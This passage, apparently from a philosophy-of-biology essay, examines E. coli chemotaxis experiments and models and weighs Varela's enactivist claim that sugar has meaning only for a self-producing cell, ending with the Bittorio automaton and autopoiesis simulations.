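$$\frac{v_d}{v_0} \le F\sqrt{\frac{\dot I \ln 2}{12\,D_r}}.$$

Here *v*<sub>d</sub> is the average speed up the gradient, *v*<sub>0</sub> is the swimming speed, and *D*<sub>r</sub> measures how quickly random jostling turns a running cell off course. *F* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the cell runs and tumbles, and was 0.53 for the typical cell. With a hundredth of a bit per second, a cell could climb at about 6% of its swimming speed. Climbing twice as fast would take four times the information, because of the square root. Real cells climbed at about 66% of the maximum speed possible with the information they had, so they used it fairly efficiently.

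*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024) compares the measured rate at which cells gain information with the physical limit set by the random arrival of molecules at the cell's surface. A typical cell's rate is orders of magnitude below this limit, because most of the information is lost between the arrival of the molecules and the response of CheA. By the paper's formula, climbing speed is proportional to the square root of the information rate, so a cell with a hundredth of the available information would climb at a tenth of the speed of an ideal cell.

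The attractant in the 2021 measurements was methyl-aspartate, a chemical similar enough to the amino acid aspartate to bind to the same receptor. The cells used their information efficiently to swim towards it, even though *E. coli* can't use it as food.

### What attracts and what feeds

Methyl-aspartate isn't an exception. In the 1960s Julius Adler, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, investigated whether bacteria detect an attractant itself or some result of using it, such as an intermediate product or the energy released. His 1969 article *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria*, parts of which Lecuit reproduces, describes the test he used. Adler filled a fine glass tube with a solution of a chemical, left the open end in a suspension of *E. coli* for an hour, washed the outside, and counted the bacteria that had swum in.

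The cells grew well on some chemicals that didn't attract them, including glycerol and pyruvate. *E. coli* begins to use serine by turning it into pyruvate, so if the cells were responding to something they made from serine, pyruvate should have attracted them too. But they swam towards serine and didn't respond to pyruvate. Pyruvate hadn't disabled the response, because the cells still swam towards attractants when it was present.

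Other chemicals attracted cells that couldn't use them. Adler tested two mutants that lacked three enzymes needed to use galactose, one with a defect in each of the three genes and one missing the genes altogether. Both swam strongly towards galactose. Normal cells also swam towards chemicals that resemble attractants but are nearly useless as food. D-fucose, for example, is galactose with one oxygen atom missing, and it fits the galactose receptor.

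Other mutants had the opposite defect and used a chemical normally but no longer swam towards it. Adler inferred that they lacked a particular receptor, and that *E. coli* had at least five kinds, for glucose, galactose, ribose, aspartate and serine. He and his colleagues had earlier isolated 40 mutants that swam vigorously but didn't respond to attractants. The one they studied most closely consumed serine well but didn't follow it. Adler concluded that extensive metabolism of a chemical is neither required nor sufficient for attraction.

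This is convincing for galactose and serine, because the experiments show that bacteria can be attracted to each without using it, and can use it without being attracted to it. Glucose is less straightforward, because part of the response to it depends on the proteins that bring it into the cell and attach a phosphate group to it, which is the first step in using it.

Metabolism can also affect how many receptors a cell has. *Control of the receptor for galactose taxis in Salmonella typhimurium* reports that exposing normal *Salmonella* to fucose increases their response to galactose, but exposing them to galactose does not. In mutants that lack the enzyme for the first step in using galactose, exposure to galactose also increases the response. The number of receptors seems to rise when unused galactose collects inside the cell. Galactose can attract a cell without feeding it, but what the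 cell does with galactose affects how strongly it responds later.

### The trouble with sucrose

Philosophers who write about a bacterium swimming towards sugar often use sucrose, or table sugar, as their example. The two widely used families of *E. coli* laboratory strains, K-12 (which Adler's cells came from) and B, can't use sucrose because they lack the genes for taking it in and splitting it into glucose and fructose. A laboratory strain called W has these genes, as do many wild strains, though probably fewer than half.

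A K-12 cell in a solution of pure sucrose will therefore starve, unless something else splits the sugar first, as yeast does outside its own cells. Engineers have given K-12 the missing genes, which let it live on the same solution. So sucrose is food for some strains of *E. coli* but not others, and a strain that swims towards a sugar can't necessarily live on it. Glucose is a safer example, since normal *E. coli* swims towards it and grows on it.

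### Cells that respond to their own energy

Adler's results led most researchers to study receptors for particular chemicals, but they didn't rule out a second route through metabolism. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews the evidence for one. *E. coli* swims towards oxygen only if it can use the oxygen, and its responses to proline and succinate also depend on metabolism. Researchers call this energy taxis because the cell moves in response to changes in its own energy production, usually in the chain of reactions that passes electrons from food to oxygen. One *E. coli* receptor, Aer, responds to the state of this chain from inside the cell and, like the other receptors, acts on the flagella through CheA.

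Even glycerol is in dispute. Adler found that it didn't attract *E. coli*, but Igor Zhulin and colleagues later observed attraction at similar concentrations.

In the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, energy taxis is the main form of chemotaxis, and the results are almost the reverse of Adler's. Imitations that the cell can't use don't attract it. If an experimenter blocks the cell from using one attractant, it stops swimming towards that one but still swims towards the others. If the cell already has another usable chemical, it stops responding to all the attractants researchers have tested.

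Metabolism may affect movement even more directly. Some *E. coli* cells can still perform limited chemotaxis after geneticists remove most of the usual signalling proteins. Fumarate, an ordinary product of metabolism, acts on the flagellar motor and makes clockwise rotation more likely. Egbert and colleagues suggest that fumarate might guide a cell without any receptors, but say this still needs an experimental test.

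### A simulated cell without receptors

Their own contribution is a computer model of a cell that has nothing except such a direct route. It contains a catalyst that helps to make more of itself:

$$\text{raw material} + \text{energy source} \;\xrightarrow{\text{catalyst}}\; \text{catalyst} + \text{waste}.$$

The raw material and the energy source enter the cell from outside. The catalyst breaks down constantly, so it runs out without these supplies. Nothing in the cell detects them directly. The cell swims in a straight line unless it tumbles, and its chance of tumbling at each step is proportional to the amount of catalyst it contains.

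The simulated cell tumbles more when it is doing well, whereas real *E. coli* tumbles less when conditions improve. The simulated cell doesn't move forward while it tumbles, so a cell with plenty of catalyst stays more or less where it is. A cell with little catalyst wanders at random until it reaches a place where it can make more. Egbert and colleagues call this strategy selective stopping, and the cell doesn't have to compare conditions over time to use it. Some real bacteria use it as well.

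In the first experiment, Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square with a rich patch of both supplies, and the cells collected in the patch. A later experiment had two rich patches in different corners, each with its own pair of supplies, and the cells could live on either pair. They gathered in both corners. Halfway through, the researchers treated the whole square with a chemical that destroyed one of the supplies before the cells could use it. The cells left the corner with that supply and kept gathering in the other. *A. brasilense* does the same when one attractant becomes unusable.

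In another experiment, the cells started without one of the two chemicals they needed. It was available only in a strip along the left side, while the other chemical was concentrated on the right. At first the cells wandered past the chemical on the right. Some happened to pass through the strip and absorb the missing chemical, and after that they began to gather on the right. So the same chemical attracted some cells and not others, depending on where each had been.

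Egbert and colleagues argue that such a cell can respond appropriately to conditions that neither it nor its ancestors have met. In the model, a poison that slows catalyst production also reduces tumbling, so cells leave the poisoned area even though they have no receptor for the poison. They also imagine two chemicals that are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. The simulated cell could handle this combination without new parts, whereas a cell that relied on receptors would need to evolve much special machinery.

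The model shows that this kind of behaviour is possible, but it isn't evidence that any bacterium works this way. Egbert and colleagues chose the reaction rates by hand, partly so that the effects would appear, and they say someone still has to test how far the results depend on those choices. The simulated cells use no energy to swim and never use up the food around them. The researchers also assumed a membrane, so the reactions don't have to build one. The catalyst doesn't need to make more of itself, because a simpler reaction, in which supplies turn into a product that causes tumbling, would give much of the same behaviour. The gathering therefore depends on the link between metabolism and movement, and only partly on the self-producing loop that makes the model biologically interesting.

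### Looking inward, outward or both

A cell that responds only to its metabolism can't follow a trace of food that is too weak to nourish it, even if the trace leads to a large supply. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compares the two kinds of response in a simpler model with two quantities, the food around the cell and the metabolic product inside it. The cell starves if the product runs out and bursts if it rises too high. Between these limits, whether the cell recovers or declines at a given level of food depends on how much product it already has, so a well-stocked cell can survive on an amount of food that would be too little for a depleted one.

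Egbert gave the cell four ways of changing its food supply, each with a limit on how quickly it could act:

- The first aimed for a fixed level of food and ignored the state of the metabolism.
- The second aimed for a fixed level of product and ignored the food.
- The third increased the food when the product was falling and reduced it when the product was rising.
- The fourth switched between the first and third, relying on the third when the product was low and on the first when it was high.

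The first two rules both fail when a badly depleted cell starts with more food than its usual target. The first rule reduces the supply towards the target, and the cell starves, although a little more food for a short time would have saved it. The second rule correctly increases the supply but doesn't stop until the product has nearly recovered, and by then there is so much food that the cell bursts.

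The third rule saves the cell from both fates, and cells using it survived from more starting points than cells using either of the first two. It responds only to the metabolism, but it is indirectly sensitive to food because the rate at which the product changes also depends on the food. Some of the cells it saves settle close to death, where a small disturbance could kill them. Cells using the combined rule survived from the most starting points, and all of Egbert's example cells reached a safer state with it. The rule that ignored metabolism did worse than the third rule, and the one that aimed for a fixed level of product did worst, so responding to one's own metabolism isn't necessarily better than responding to one's surroundings.

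Egbert tuned each rule for the best result before comparing them, but the combined rule had six adjustable settings and the others had two, which may account for some of its lead. He also notes that the ranking of the first two rules might change with different numbers. He included death by overfeeding, which may be rare or absent in modern bacteria, because otherwise a cell could do well by eating as much as possible. The more general result is easier to accept. When the right amount of food depends on the cell's condition, a rule that ignores either the food or the condition will sometimes be wrong.

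A second set of simulations, in which the cells swam along a gradient, gave a similar ranking and suggested an experiment on real bacteria. Biologists could starve some cells, overfeed others and release both into the same gradient. The two groups should move in the same way if the cells respond only to their surroundings, but spread out differently if metabolism also affects their movement.

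## Varela's argument that sugar means food only to a living cell

Varela thought that sugar means something to a bacterium, and that a description of what the cell computes leaves this meaning out. Experiments can show how far the bacterium's swimming depends on its receptors and how far on its metabolism, but they don't settle whether he was right. Someone could accept every result and still conclude that the cell is a very small computer, and that the word "meaning" describes nothing beyond what it computes.

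### What the cell computes

On the computational account, the chemicals in the chemotaxis pathway carry the values of variables. The attractant on the receptors encodes the present concentration, the methyl groups store a past one, CheA's activity reflects the difference, and the motor acts on that difference. A stripped-down version needs only two equations:

$$y = x - m, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{y}{\tau}.$$

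Here *x* is the logarithm of the concentration, *m* is the stored value, and *τ* is the time *m* takes to catch up with *x*, roughly ten seconds. The larger *y* is, the longer the cell tends to wait before it tumbles. If the concentration stays constant, *m* catches up with *x*, *y* falls to zero and the cell tumbles at its usual rate. Suppose a cell could swim straight at 20 micrometres a second up a gradient in which the concentration rises by a factor of 2.7 every 20 millimetres. Then *x* would rise by 0.001 each second, and *y* would settle at 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. If the cell swam down the gradient instead, *y* would settle at −0.01.

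Biologists can test this description by changing the variables, so it is more than a loose way of talking. In a cell without CheR and CheB, *m* can't change, so the equations correctly predict that the cell will hardly ever tumble in a rich broth. The account also explains why *E. coli* swims towards methyl-aspartate, which it can't eat. The computation runs from the receptor to the motor and doesn't include what happens to the molecule afterwards. Searle would object that *y* is a difference only for the biologist who wrote the equation, but cells were comparing concentrations long before there were biologists.

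If a mutation made a large *y* bring the next tumble forward, the cell would compute the same difference just as accurately but drift away from the sugar. Nothing in the equations makes this wiring worse than the usual one. Ward, Silverman and Villalobos (2017), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on enactivism, describe the wider view that organisms give significance to their surroundings by representing them in the service of adaptive behaviour. A defender of the computational account can say that the mutant's behaviour isn't adaptive, but then has to explain what makes behaviour good or bad for a cell. Natural selection is one possible answer, but Varela bases his on what the cell is doing now.

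### Environment and world

Varela agrees that a biologist can analyse a bacterium in a sucrose gradient in terms of the viscosity of the liquid, the beat of the flagella and the sugar's effect on the membrane. But a drop of sugar solution has countless physical properties, and biologists pick out these ones because they affect how the cell feeds. Without the cell, the gradient would obey the same laws of diffusion, but nothing would make it more important than anything else in the drop. Varela distinguishes the organism's environment, which is its surroundings as an observer describes them, from its world, which is its surroundings as they matter to the organism. He calls the difference between them the "surplus of signification".

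Suppose cells of two E. coli strains, K-12 and W, swim side by side in a sucrose solution. Their chemical environment is the same, but W cells can live on sucrose and K-12 cells can't, so sucrose is food in the W cells' world and not in the K-12 cells' world. Studying the sucrose molecule alone wouldn't reveal this difference.

Varela locates sugar's significance in the connection between a local event, such as a molecule entering the cell, and the whole network of processes that keeps the cell going. A rock also comes into contact with sugar, but it has no such network, so no interaction with sugar matters more to it than any other. Varela doesn't think that something inside the cell interprets the sugar, or that cells invent their worlds. Sucrose has to be able to form a gradient and get through a membrane, whatever any cell does with it.

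In Varela's key sentence, sucrose has significance as food only when a bacterium swims up the gradient and its metabolism uses the sugar in a way that lets its identity continue. Taken literally, this would mean that glycerol wasn't food to Adler's cells, even though they could live on it, because it didn't attract them. Varela probably didn't intend this. Evan Thompson, a philosopher who worked with Varela for many years, avoids the problem in *Life and mind* (2004) by linking the sugar's status as a nutrient to metabolism alone. His version is easier to defend, but it makes the swimming irrelevant to whether something is food.

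Varela also says that significance always starts with a breakdown in self-production, which may be as small as a change in the concentration of a metabolic product or as large as a tear in the membrane. The cell then acts on what it lacks. This account fits bacteria such as *Azospirillum* quite well, since they respond to changes in their own energy supply. It is harder to apply to *E. coli*, which will follow serine even when it isn't short of anything.

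### What Varela said about computation

In *Patterns of Life*, Varela uses the bacterium to argue against a purely physical and chemical description, not against the computational account of chemotaxis. He complains there about "informational jargon" and denies that a genetic program directs the cell, but he doesn't discuss whether receptors encode anything. He attacks computationalism by name only when he turns to nervous systems. By computationalism he means the idea that a brain processes information from outside, step by step, until it has reconstructed the world in a central representation, and he says this "will not do for biology, nor for AI". Even if he is right about brains, this objection doesn't apply to the chemotaxis pathway, which compares two concentrations and adjusts a motor without reconstructing anything.

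The passage about the bacterium goes back to a 1991 essay, *Organism: A Meshwork of Selfless Selves*. Ten years earlier, also speaking as a neurobiologist, Varela gave a talk at Stanford that Thompson, in *Living Ways of Sense Making* (2011), calls an early critique of the view that the brain works by representing things. In his 1979 book, *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, Varela defines an autonomous system as a network of processes that depend on each other, form a unit and determine how that unit can interact with its surroundings. A bacterium fits the definition, but the definition doesn't explain what is wrong with calling chemotaxis a computation.

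He comes closest in a talk he gave in Dublin in 1992. McMullin's *Autopoiesis and Perception* prints the opening, in which Varela contrasts the new interest in embedded agents with the "symbol-processing views" of the 1970s. In *Autopoiesis y una Biología de la Intencionalidad* (2003), a posthumous Spanish translation of the talk, Varela calls the surplus of signification the mother of intentionality. He adds that whatever disturbs a cell from outside is not information, and that there are no bits in the environment for the cell to collect. In physical terms there is only "stuff", which is for no one until a body gives it form.

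This criticism applies to one idea of information, which a computational biologist needn't hold. The mutual information between the sugar and CheA's activity is a relation between the two, so nobody has to suppose that it was in the sugar beforehand.

Thompson comes nearer to an explicit argument in *Mind in Life* (2007). Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, quote him as saying that closed systems are sources of their own activity and that we shouldn't see them as devices for "converting input instructions into output products". His examples include single cells, and he contrasts them with a bank machine, which people design and control from outside. The argument against a computational account of the bacterium is therefore a reconstruction from Varela's and Thompson's work. It is most convincing as a claim that the account is incomplete, because the equations don't explain why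 one wiring is better for the cell.

### The argument in four steps

The reconstruction goes like this:

1. Something can mean anything to a system itself, and not just to its users, only if the system has a norm of its own, a standard by which things go well or badly for it.
2. A precarious system that produces itself has such a norm, which is its own continuation.
3. Whatever bears on its continuation therefore matters to it. Sugar that keeps a bacterium going means food to the bacterium.
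4. A machine that other people maintain, and whose goals they set, has no norm of its own. The differences it detects have meaning only for them.

According to this argument, the usual wiring of the chemotaxis pathway is right because a cell wired that way gets more of what it needs to stay alive.

The second step includes precariousness because closure alone does not seem to be enough. Varela (1988), in *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation*, asks how meaning could arise for a system that no list of inputs and outputs can specify. He answers that if a system has operational closure, the history of its interactions will settle what is relevant to it and bring forth "a world of signification". Varela, Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch describe such a system in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Bittorio is a simulated ring of cells, each of which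 is either on or off and changes according to its neighbours' states. The ring drifts through random zeros and ones, which can change the cells they hit. With one set of rules, an odd number of hits in the same place switches the ring to a new pattern, while an even number leaves it as it was, though nobody designed it to detect odd numbers.

Bittorio shows that a system's own organisation can determine which differences affect it. Odd sequences, in Bateson's phrase, make a difference. But neither pattern is better for Bittorio than the other, so nothing matters to it. A norm requires that something can go wrong, and precariousness adds that possibility. Thompson, who takes the idea from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, gives the example of a cell that someone breaks open. Its metabolic molecules diffuse away because the reactions that kept them together depended on one another.

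Thompson's earlier summary in *Life and mind* has different steps: life is self-production, self-production gives rise to a self, a self has a world, having a world is making sense of the environment, and making sense is cognition. The summary needs a norm at the point where the organism's world becomes a place of attraction and repulsion, because a self could have surroundings of its own, as Bittorio does, without anything in them being good or bad.

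### Kant's tree, Jonas's metabolism and a change of mind

The idea that living things have purposes of their own, without a designer, comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant compares a watch with a tree. One wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't produce it, and a watch can't replace a missing part. A tree makes its own leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. Kant calls the tree a natural purpose because it is both cause and effect of itself. He thinks we have to judge organisms as if they had purposes, because we couldn't make sense of them otherwise, but that we can't know that nature really contains purposes.

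In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas drops the "as if" and starts from metabolism. An organism constantly replaces its matter, so it isn't tied to any particular molecules, but it can't stop replacing them. Jonas calls this condition needful freedom. According to Thompson, Jonas concludes from this that an organism is a self whose existence is its own doing, that it is always at risk, and that its need to renew itself divides events into favourable and unfavourable ones. Elsewhere in the book, Jonas contrasts organisms with feedback machines, such as a torpedo that steers towards its target. The machine still exists when it is switched off, whereas an organism has to keep renewing itself to exist.

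Varela came late to the view that purpose belongs to living itself. He and Humberto Maturana, with whom he developed the theory of autopoiesis, had called living systems "purposeless". In *Patterns of Life*, Varela still describes a cell as acting on what is missing "so that" its identity might continue, but insists that "no teleology" (explanation by purposes) "is implied". In June 1999, Thompson objected that this didn't fit with Varela's commitment to phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. According to Thompson, Varela replied by email that he was "still quite suspicious" of purpose and preferred to talk about sense-making. Thompson thought sense-making was already teleological. In December, Varela wrote that "in a funny way you do recover a full fledged teleology", and that it belongs to living itself. He and Andreas Weber published this view in *Life after Kant*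 (2002), calling it intrinsic teleology.

Thompson reconciles the two positions by suggesting that a biologist can define self-production without mentioning purposes, as Maturana and Varela did, and that purpose then appears in an actual cell's dealings with its environment. This doesn't explain why purpose should appear there. If we take the 1997 denial of teleology strictly, it is hard to see how continuation could be a norm for the cell, so the four-step argument belongs more naturally to Weber and Varela.

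Their own defence is that we know purpose from the inside, through our wish to go on existing. When we see bacteria swim away from a repellent, we can recognise the same thing in them. Jonas says that only life can know life, and that a mind without a body, even one that knew the position of every particle, would never notice an organism.

That may be how we get the concept of purpose, but it doesn't show which things have purposes. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Nearly everyone described the shapes as characters who chased, fought and hid, which suggests that embodied beings easily see purposes even in things that have none.

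### Is continuing a norm or only a fact?

A candle flame needs oxygen to keep burning, and nitrogen doesn't help it. Villalobos and Ward point out that nobody concludes from this that oxygen is valuable to the flame or that the flame seeks it. If "sugar matters to the bacterium" means only that the bacterium lasts longer with sugar, then oxygen matters to the flame in the same sense. The bacterium's dependence on sugar doesn't establish that sugar matters to it in any stronger sense.

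Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, consider several conditions that might exclude such cases. Responding to some things and not others is too common, since water mixes with wine but not with oil. Requiring the system to survive the interaction doesn't exclude a metal bowl, which reacts selectively with water and oxygen and is still a bowl after it rusts. Requiring the system to maintain itself by its own activity still includes flames and stars, and some writers on complex systems do see the beginnings of purpose in them.

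An enactivist can answer that a flame makes neither its wick nor a boundary, so it doesn't produce itself as a cell does. This physical difference is real, but Villalobos and Ward ask why a more complete circle of causes should turn a fact about persistence into a norm, and it isn't obvious that the extra chemistry would do so. Thompson himself now holds that self-production alone isn't enough, and that a living thing must also be able to register whether its conditions are improving and act accordingly, an ability Di Paolo calls adaptivity.

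Abramova and Villalobos have another explanation of why organisms look purposeful. They borrow it from Ashby, who noticed that a pendulum always swings back towards the centre, whichever way you push it, and that a medieval scientist would have said it seeks the centre. Any stable system gives this impression, and the impression gets stronger as the stability gets more complicated. A thermostat keeps one quantity steady and a greenhouse three or four. An animal regulates dozens, which affect each other, and if its behaviour fails to bring one of them back into range, it tries something else. An animal also falls apart without a supply of energy and matter, whereas a thermostat just stops if you cut the power. Abramova and Villalobos think this explains the appearance of purpose in the same way that the Earth's rotation explains why the Sun seems to go round us.

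The comparison with the Sun assumes that purpose in organisms is an illusion, which is what it was meant to show. Astronomers explained the Sun's apparent motion and also found that the Sun doesn't go round the Earth. But explaining something doesn't always show that it is unreal. Heat is still real now that physicists have explained it as the motion of molecules, and purpose in organisms could likewise be a complicated kind of stability. To show that it is an illusion, we would need to know what real purpose requires and that bacteria lack it.

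Still, whoever claims that continuation is a norm has to show it. The best argument I can construct for Varela is that if the bacterium fails to continue, there is nothing left for any other standard to apply to. But this makes continuation a precondition of everything the bacterium does, not its purpose. A climber has to keep breathing to reach the summit, but she doesn't climb in order to breathe. Bacteria don't always act to preserve themselves either. Some strains of *E. coli* carry genes for toxins called colicins, and under stress a few of the cells make the toxin and burst, releasing it and killing competitors, which benefits relatives that are immune to it. If the cell's only norm is its own continuation, bursting is a failure, although natural selection explains it easily.

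The second step is therefore weaker than it looks. Sugar is objectively good for a bacterium in the sense that it helps the bacterium stay alive, and nobody has to choose that standard for it. The claim that staying alive matters to the bacterium goes further, and Weber and Varela support it mainly by comparison with ourselves.

### Whose point of view is it?

Maturana accepted that living systems are closed and self-producing, but his conclusion was nearly the opposite of Varela's. He held that the environment exists only for an observer, and that a living system "has no way of making the distinction" between inside and outside.

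Villalobos and Ward defend him by contrasting an arrow, which has a beginning, an end and a direction, with a circle, which has none of these. A cell's sensing and movement depend on each other, so its behaviour forms a circle. We can start describing that circle at the receptors or at the flagella, and the causes are the same either way. The cell seems to be directed at the sugar because we are observing it from outside, where the sugar is. Villalobos and Ward compare this to asking whether a moving object is approaching or going away, which depends on where you stand.

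This is a good objection to anyone who tries to derive directedness from the loop of sensing and moving alone. A thermostat and its room also form a loop, but a bacterium builds a membrane as well. A biologist can choose where to start tracing the loop but not where the membrane is, and the reactions that repair the cell take place on one side of it. So the distinction between inside and outside doesn't depend on an observer, even if the cell can't represent it. Yet the membrane doesn't account for directedness, because separating the cell from the sugar doesn't make the sugar a goal.

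Thompson tries to supply the direction by responding to an objection from the philosopher Donn Welton. Welton says the sugar also acts on the cell, pulling it into certain rhythms and movements, and that this is what makes it an attractant. Thompson accepts this but adds that the relation is lopsided, because the organism can adjust how it interacts with its surroundings, like a bird gliding on the wind, while the surroundings usually don't adjust themselves to it. This is true of the bacterium, but a thermostat also adjusts how the furnace affects the room, so it can't explain why the bacterium has a point of view and the thermostat doesn't. Thompson would have to add that the bacterium makes the adjustments for its own sake, which brings back the question about norms.

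### From mattering to being about something

Varela claims that sugar matters to the bacterium, and also that the link between an organism and its world is "the very essence of intentionality". But something can matter a great deal to an organism that has no state about it, as carbon monoxide can. So even if sugar does matter to the bacterium, we need a further reason to think that something in the cell is about sugar, and that reason has to allow for mistakes.

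The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) that simple organisms have no internal states with content. A state with content represents things as being a certain way, so it can be true or false. The cell's internal states vary with the sugar, but such variation can't be false. Hutto nevertheless thinks that an organism can be directed at things without representing them, as a frog is when it snaps at a fly. He and Glenda Satne call this Ur-intentionality and explain it by what the organism's ancestors responded to.

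Hutto rejects beliefs in frogs because we read them into the animal. Abramova and Villalobos reply that we read in the directedness as well. They again argue that the loop of sensing and moving has no direction of its own. As with the membrane, I think this shows only that the loop isn't enough for directedness. On Hutto's account, directedness comes from evolutionary history, which the shape of the loop doesn't reveal.

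The chemicals that attract *E. coli* without feeding it are a good test here. By Varela's standard methyl-aspartate isn't food, yet the cell swims towards it. Has the cell made a mistake? There are at least three ways to answer:

- If the cell's state is about whatever fits the receptor, there is no mistake, because methyl-aspartate does fit.
- If it is about food, the cell is wrong.
- If it is about whatever helped the cell's ancestors, the cell is also wrong, but the error depends on history and not on how the cell produces itself now.

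Varela needs the second answer, but the norm of continuation doesn't establish it. We can conclude from that norm at most that swimming towards methyl-aspartate does the cell no good. This doesn't show that the cell took the chemical for food, because it could have been responding correctly to a chemical that happens to be useless. And one short detour may have no effect on whether a healthy cell survives.

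Thompson's wording suggests another reply. He says that sugar and aspartate have valence as attractants and significance as food. If these are separate properties, methyl-aspartate has valence without significance, and glycerol had significance without valence for Adler's cells. I think this describes the experiments correctly. But the valence then comes from the receptors and the wiring, which the computational account already covers, and only the significance comes from metabolism. It also means that Thompson is wrong to say that bacteria swim up a sucrose gradient *because* sucrose is food for them. Mutants that can't use galactose swim towards it just as readily. In normal cells, the fact that a sugar is food may explain why the receptor evolved, but it isn't what makes an individual cell swim towards the sugar.

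A chemical that attracts *Azospirillum* stops attracting it when the cell can no longer use it. Varela's account therefore fits this species much better than the species philosophers usually write about. Even here, though, the cell responds to its own energy supply, and it isn't clear that any of its states is about the chemical outside.

Enactivists have retreated somewhat from the claim that all life is cognitive. The philosopher Margaret Boden objected that this claim confuses cognition with adaptation. In 2004 Thompson answered that every living organism is adapted, whereas cognition is the activity of making sense of things that keeps it adapted. By 2011 he preferred to say that a single cell makes sense of its surroundings but isn't cognitive, if cognition requires being directed at objects. Seeing a cup as an object means taking it as one thing with a far side you can't currently see,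 and there is no reason to think that a bacterium does anything like that with sugar.

Fermín Fulda reaches a similar conclusion in *Natural Agency* (2017). He thinks people wrongly assume that only a thinking thing can be an agent, and so feel they must either treat bacteria as mere automata or credit them with cognition. For Fulda, an agent is something that can respond to affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that its surroundings present. A bacterium can do this, though it lacks the open-ended flexibility of a thinker. On this view, sugar can be an opportunity for the cell without any part of the cell representing sugar. Fulda starts from what the whole organism can do rather than how it produces itself, so he doesn't have to derive purpose from chemistry. But he still needs the bacterium to have goals, because an opportunity is always an opportunity for something.

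### What the argument implies about machines

The last of the four steps concerns both who maintains a machine and who sets its goals. The origin of the goals seems to matter less than Varela's followers suppose. Engineers had their own reasons for giving K-12 bacteria the genes to use sucrose, but sucrose still became food for the cells. A cell's abilities can help keep it alive even if it didn't acquire them by itself.

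Maturana would also reject Thompson's contrast between organisms, which determine themselves, and bank machines, which people control from outside. Pressing the button on a washing machine starts it, but the machine's own structure determines what happens next. The same is true of everything physical, so in this sense a washing machine determines itself as much as a bacterium does.

The remaining difference between a bank machine and a living cell is that the machine does almost nothing to keep itself in existence. When a part wears out, somebody else has to notice and replace it. Outside help doesn't remove an existing stake in survival, since a patient on a ventilator still has one, but the patient's body, unlike the bank machine, is also doing a great deal to stay alive.

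Thompson thinks the gap may be wider. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that an organism, unlike a machine, produces within itself everything that brings about its own processes, and that no computer program could fully capture such a system. If Rosen is right, Thompson says, an organism is not a machine, at least on one strict definition. The computational account of chemotaxis could still be correct, because one pathway can be computable even if the whole organism is not. Without Rosen's result, the four steps don't exclude artefacts merely for being artefacts. A machine that produced and maintained itself under precarious conditions would have the same claim to a world of its own as a bacterium.

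## Minimal self-producing systems in the computer and the test tube

If a machine that produced and maintained itself would have the same claim to a world of its own as a bacterium, it makes sense to build the simplest such machine and see what it lacks. Varela helped design two very simple systems on a computer. One, a ring called Bittorio, is closed but makes nothing, while the other, an older model, builds and repairs its own boundary. The chemist Pier Luigi Luisi and his group then made droplets that produce their own boundary from real molecules.

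### A ring that recovers from one hit but not from two

Varela ran Bittorio with 80 cells, but six are enough to show how it works. All the cells change together at each step, and a cell's next state depends on its present state and those of its two neighbours. Varela writes each rule as eight digits. The first four give the next state of a cell at 0 when its neighbours are 00, 01, 10 or 11, and the last four do the same for a cell at 1. Rule 01101110 therefore works like this:

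| Neighbours | A cell at 0 becomes | A cell at 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 1 |
| one 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 0 | 0 |

Start with 110110, remembering that the last cell is next to the first. Every 1 has one neighbour at 0 and one at 1, so it stays at 1. Every 0 lies between two 1s, so it stays at 0, and the pattern is stable. Now suppose that a 1 from the surroundings lands on the third cell. The ring goes

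111110 → 100010 → 110110

and is back where it began after two steps. If a 0 lands on a cell that was at 1, recovery takes three steps. In this pattern, any single hit disappears without trace.

But suppose that a second 1 lands on the third cell when the ring has reached 100010. The ring is then at 101010, which the rule also leaves unchanged, so it never returns to the old pattern. No cell counts the hits. The first hit unsettles the ring for two steps, and a second one on the same cell during that time prevents it from recovering. In his larger ring, Varela found that only two successive hits on the same cell changed the pattern. (With six cells, the effects of hits on different cells can run into each other, and some of these pairs also change the pattern.)

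The six-cell ring is easier to change back. Once it is at 101010, a single 0 on the third cell returns it to 100010, and from there it goes to 110110. So which hits make a lasting difference depends on what has already happened to the ring. Varela uses the term "structural coupling" for such a history of interactions, in which a system's own structure determines what each encounter does to it.

Most rings can't do this. Some settle with every cell on or every cell off, and return to that state after a hit. Others are chaotic, so a hit only replaces one disorderly pattern with another. Varela got interesting results only from rules that produce fixed stripes or repeating cycles, because these give the ring several distinguishable patterns to move between. So closure alone isn't enough to produce even Bittorio's modest abilities.

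Varela contrasts the ring with a digital computer, in which a designer assigns the meaning of each sequence of keys, whereas nobody assigned a meaning to two successive hits on the ring. He says he chose the words "significance", "relevance" and "meaning" deliberately, and that the ring performs a minimal interpretation of what it meets. But he warned his audience of immunologists not to read Bittorio as a model of how any actual cell recognises anything. He also says that the ring's world of relevance becomes apparent "to an observer". In *The Embodied Mind*, he, Thompson and Rosch add that the ring's interpretation is a long way from the kind that depends on experience.

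Even "minimal interpretation" seems too strong a term for what Bittorio does. A boulder on a ledge may rock back after one push but roll over if a second comes before it has settled. Nobody designed the boulder to detect pairs of pushes, and few people would say that it interprets them. Also, neither of Bittorio's patterns is better for Bittorio than the other.

### A membrane that repairs itself

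Bittorio's cells are there from the start, and the ring never makes or replaces one. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, had already described a model that makes parts of itself. It is a grid in which most squares hold a raw material, the substrate, and one or a few hold a catalyst. The substrate and catalyst move at random. When two units of substrate lie in suitable squares next to a catalyst, they combine into a single link. Links bond into chains, and a chain can close into a ring.

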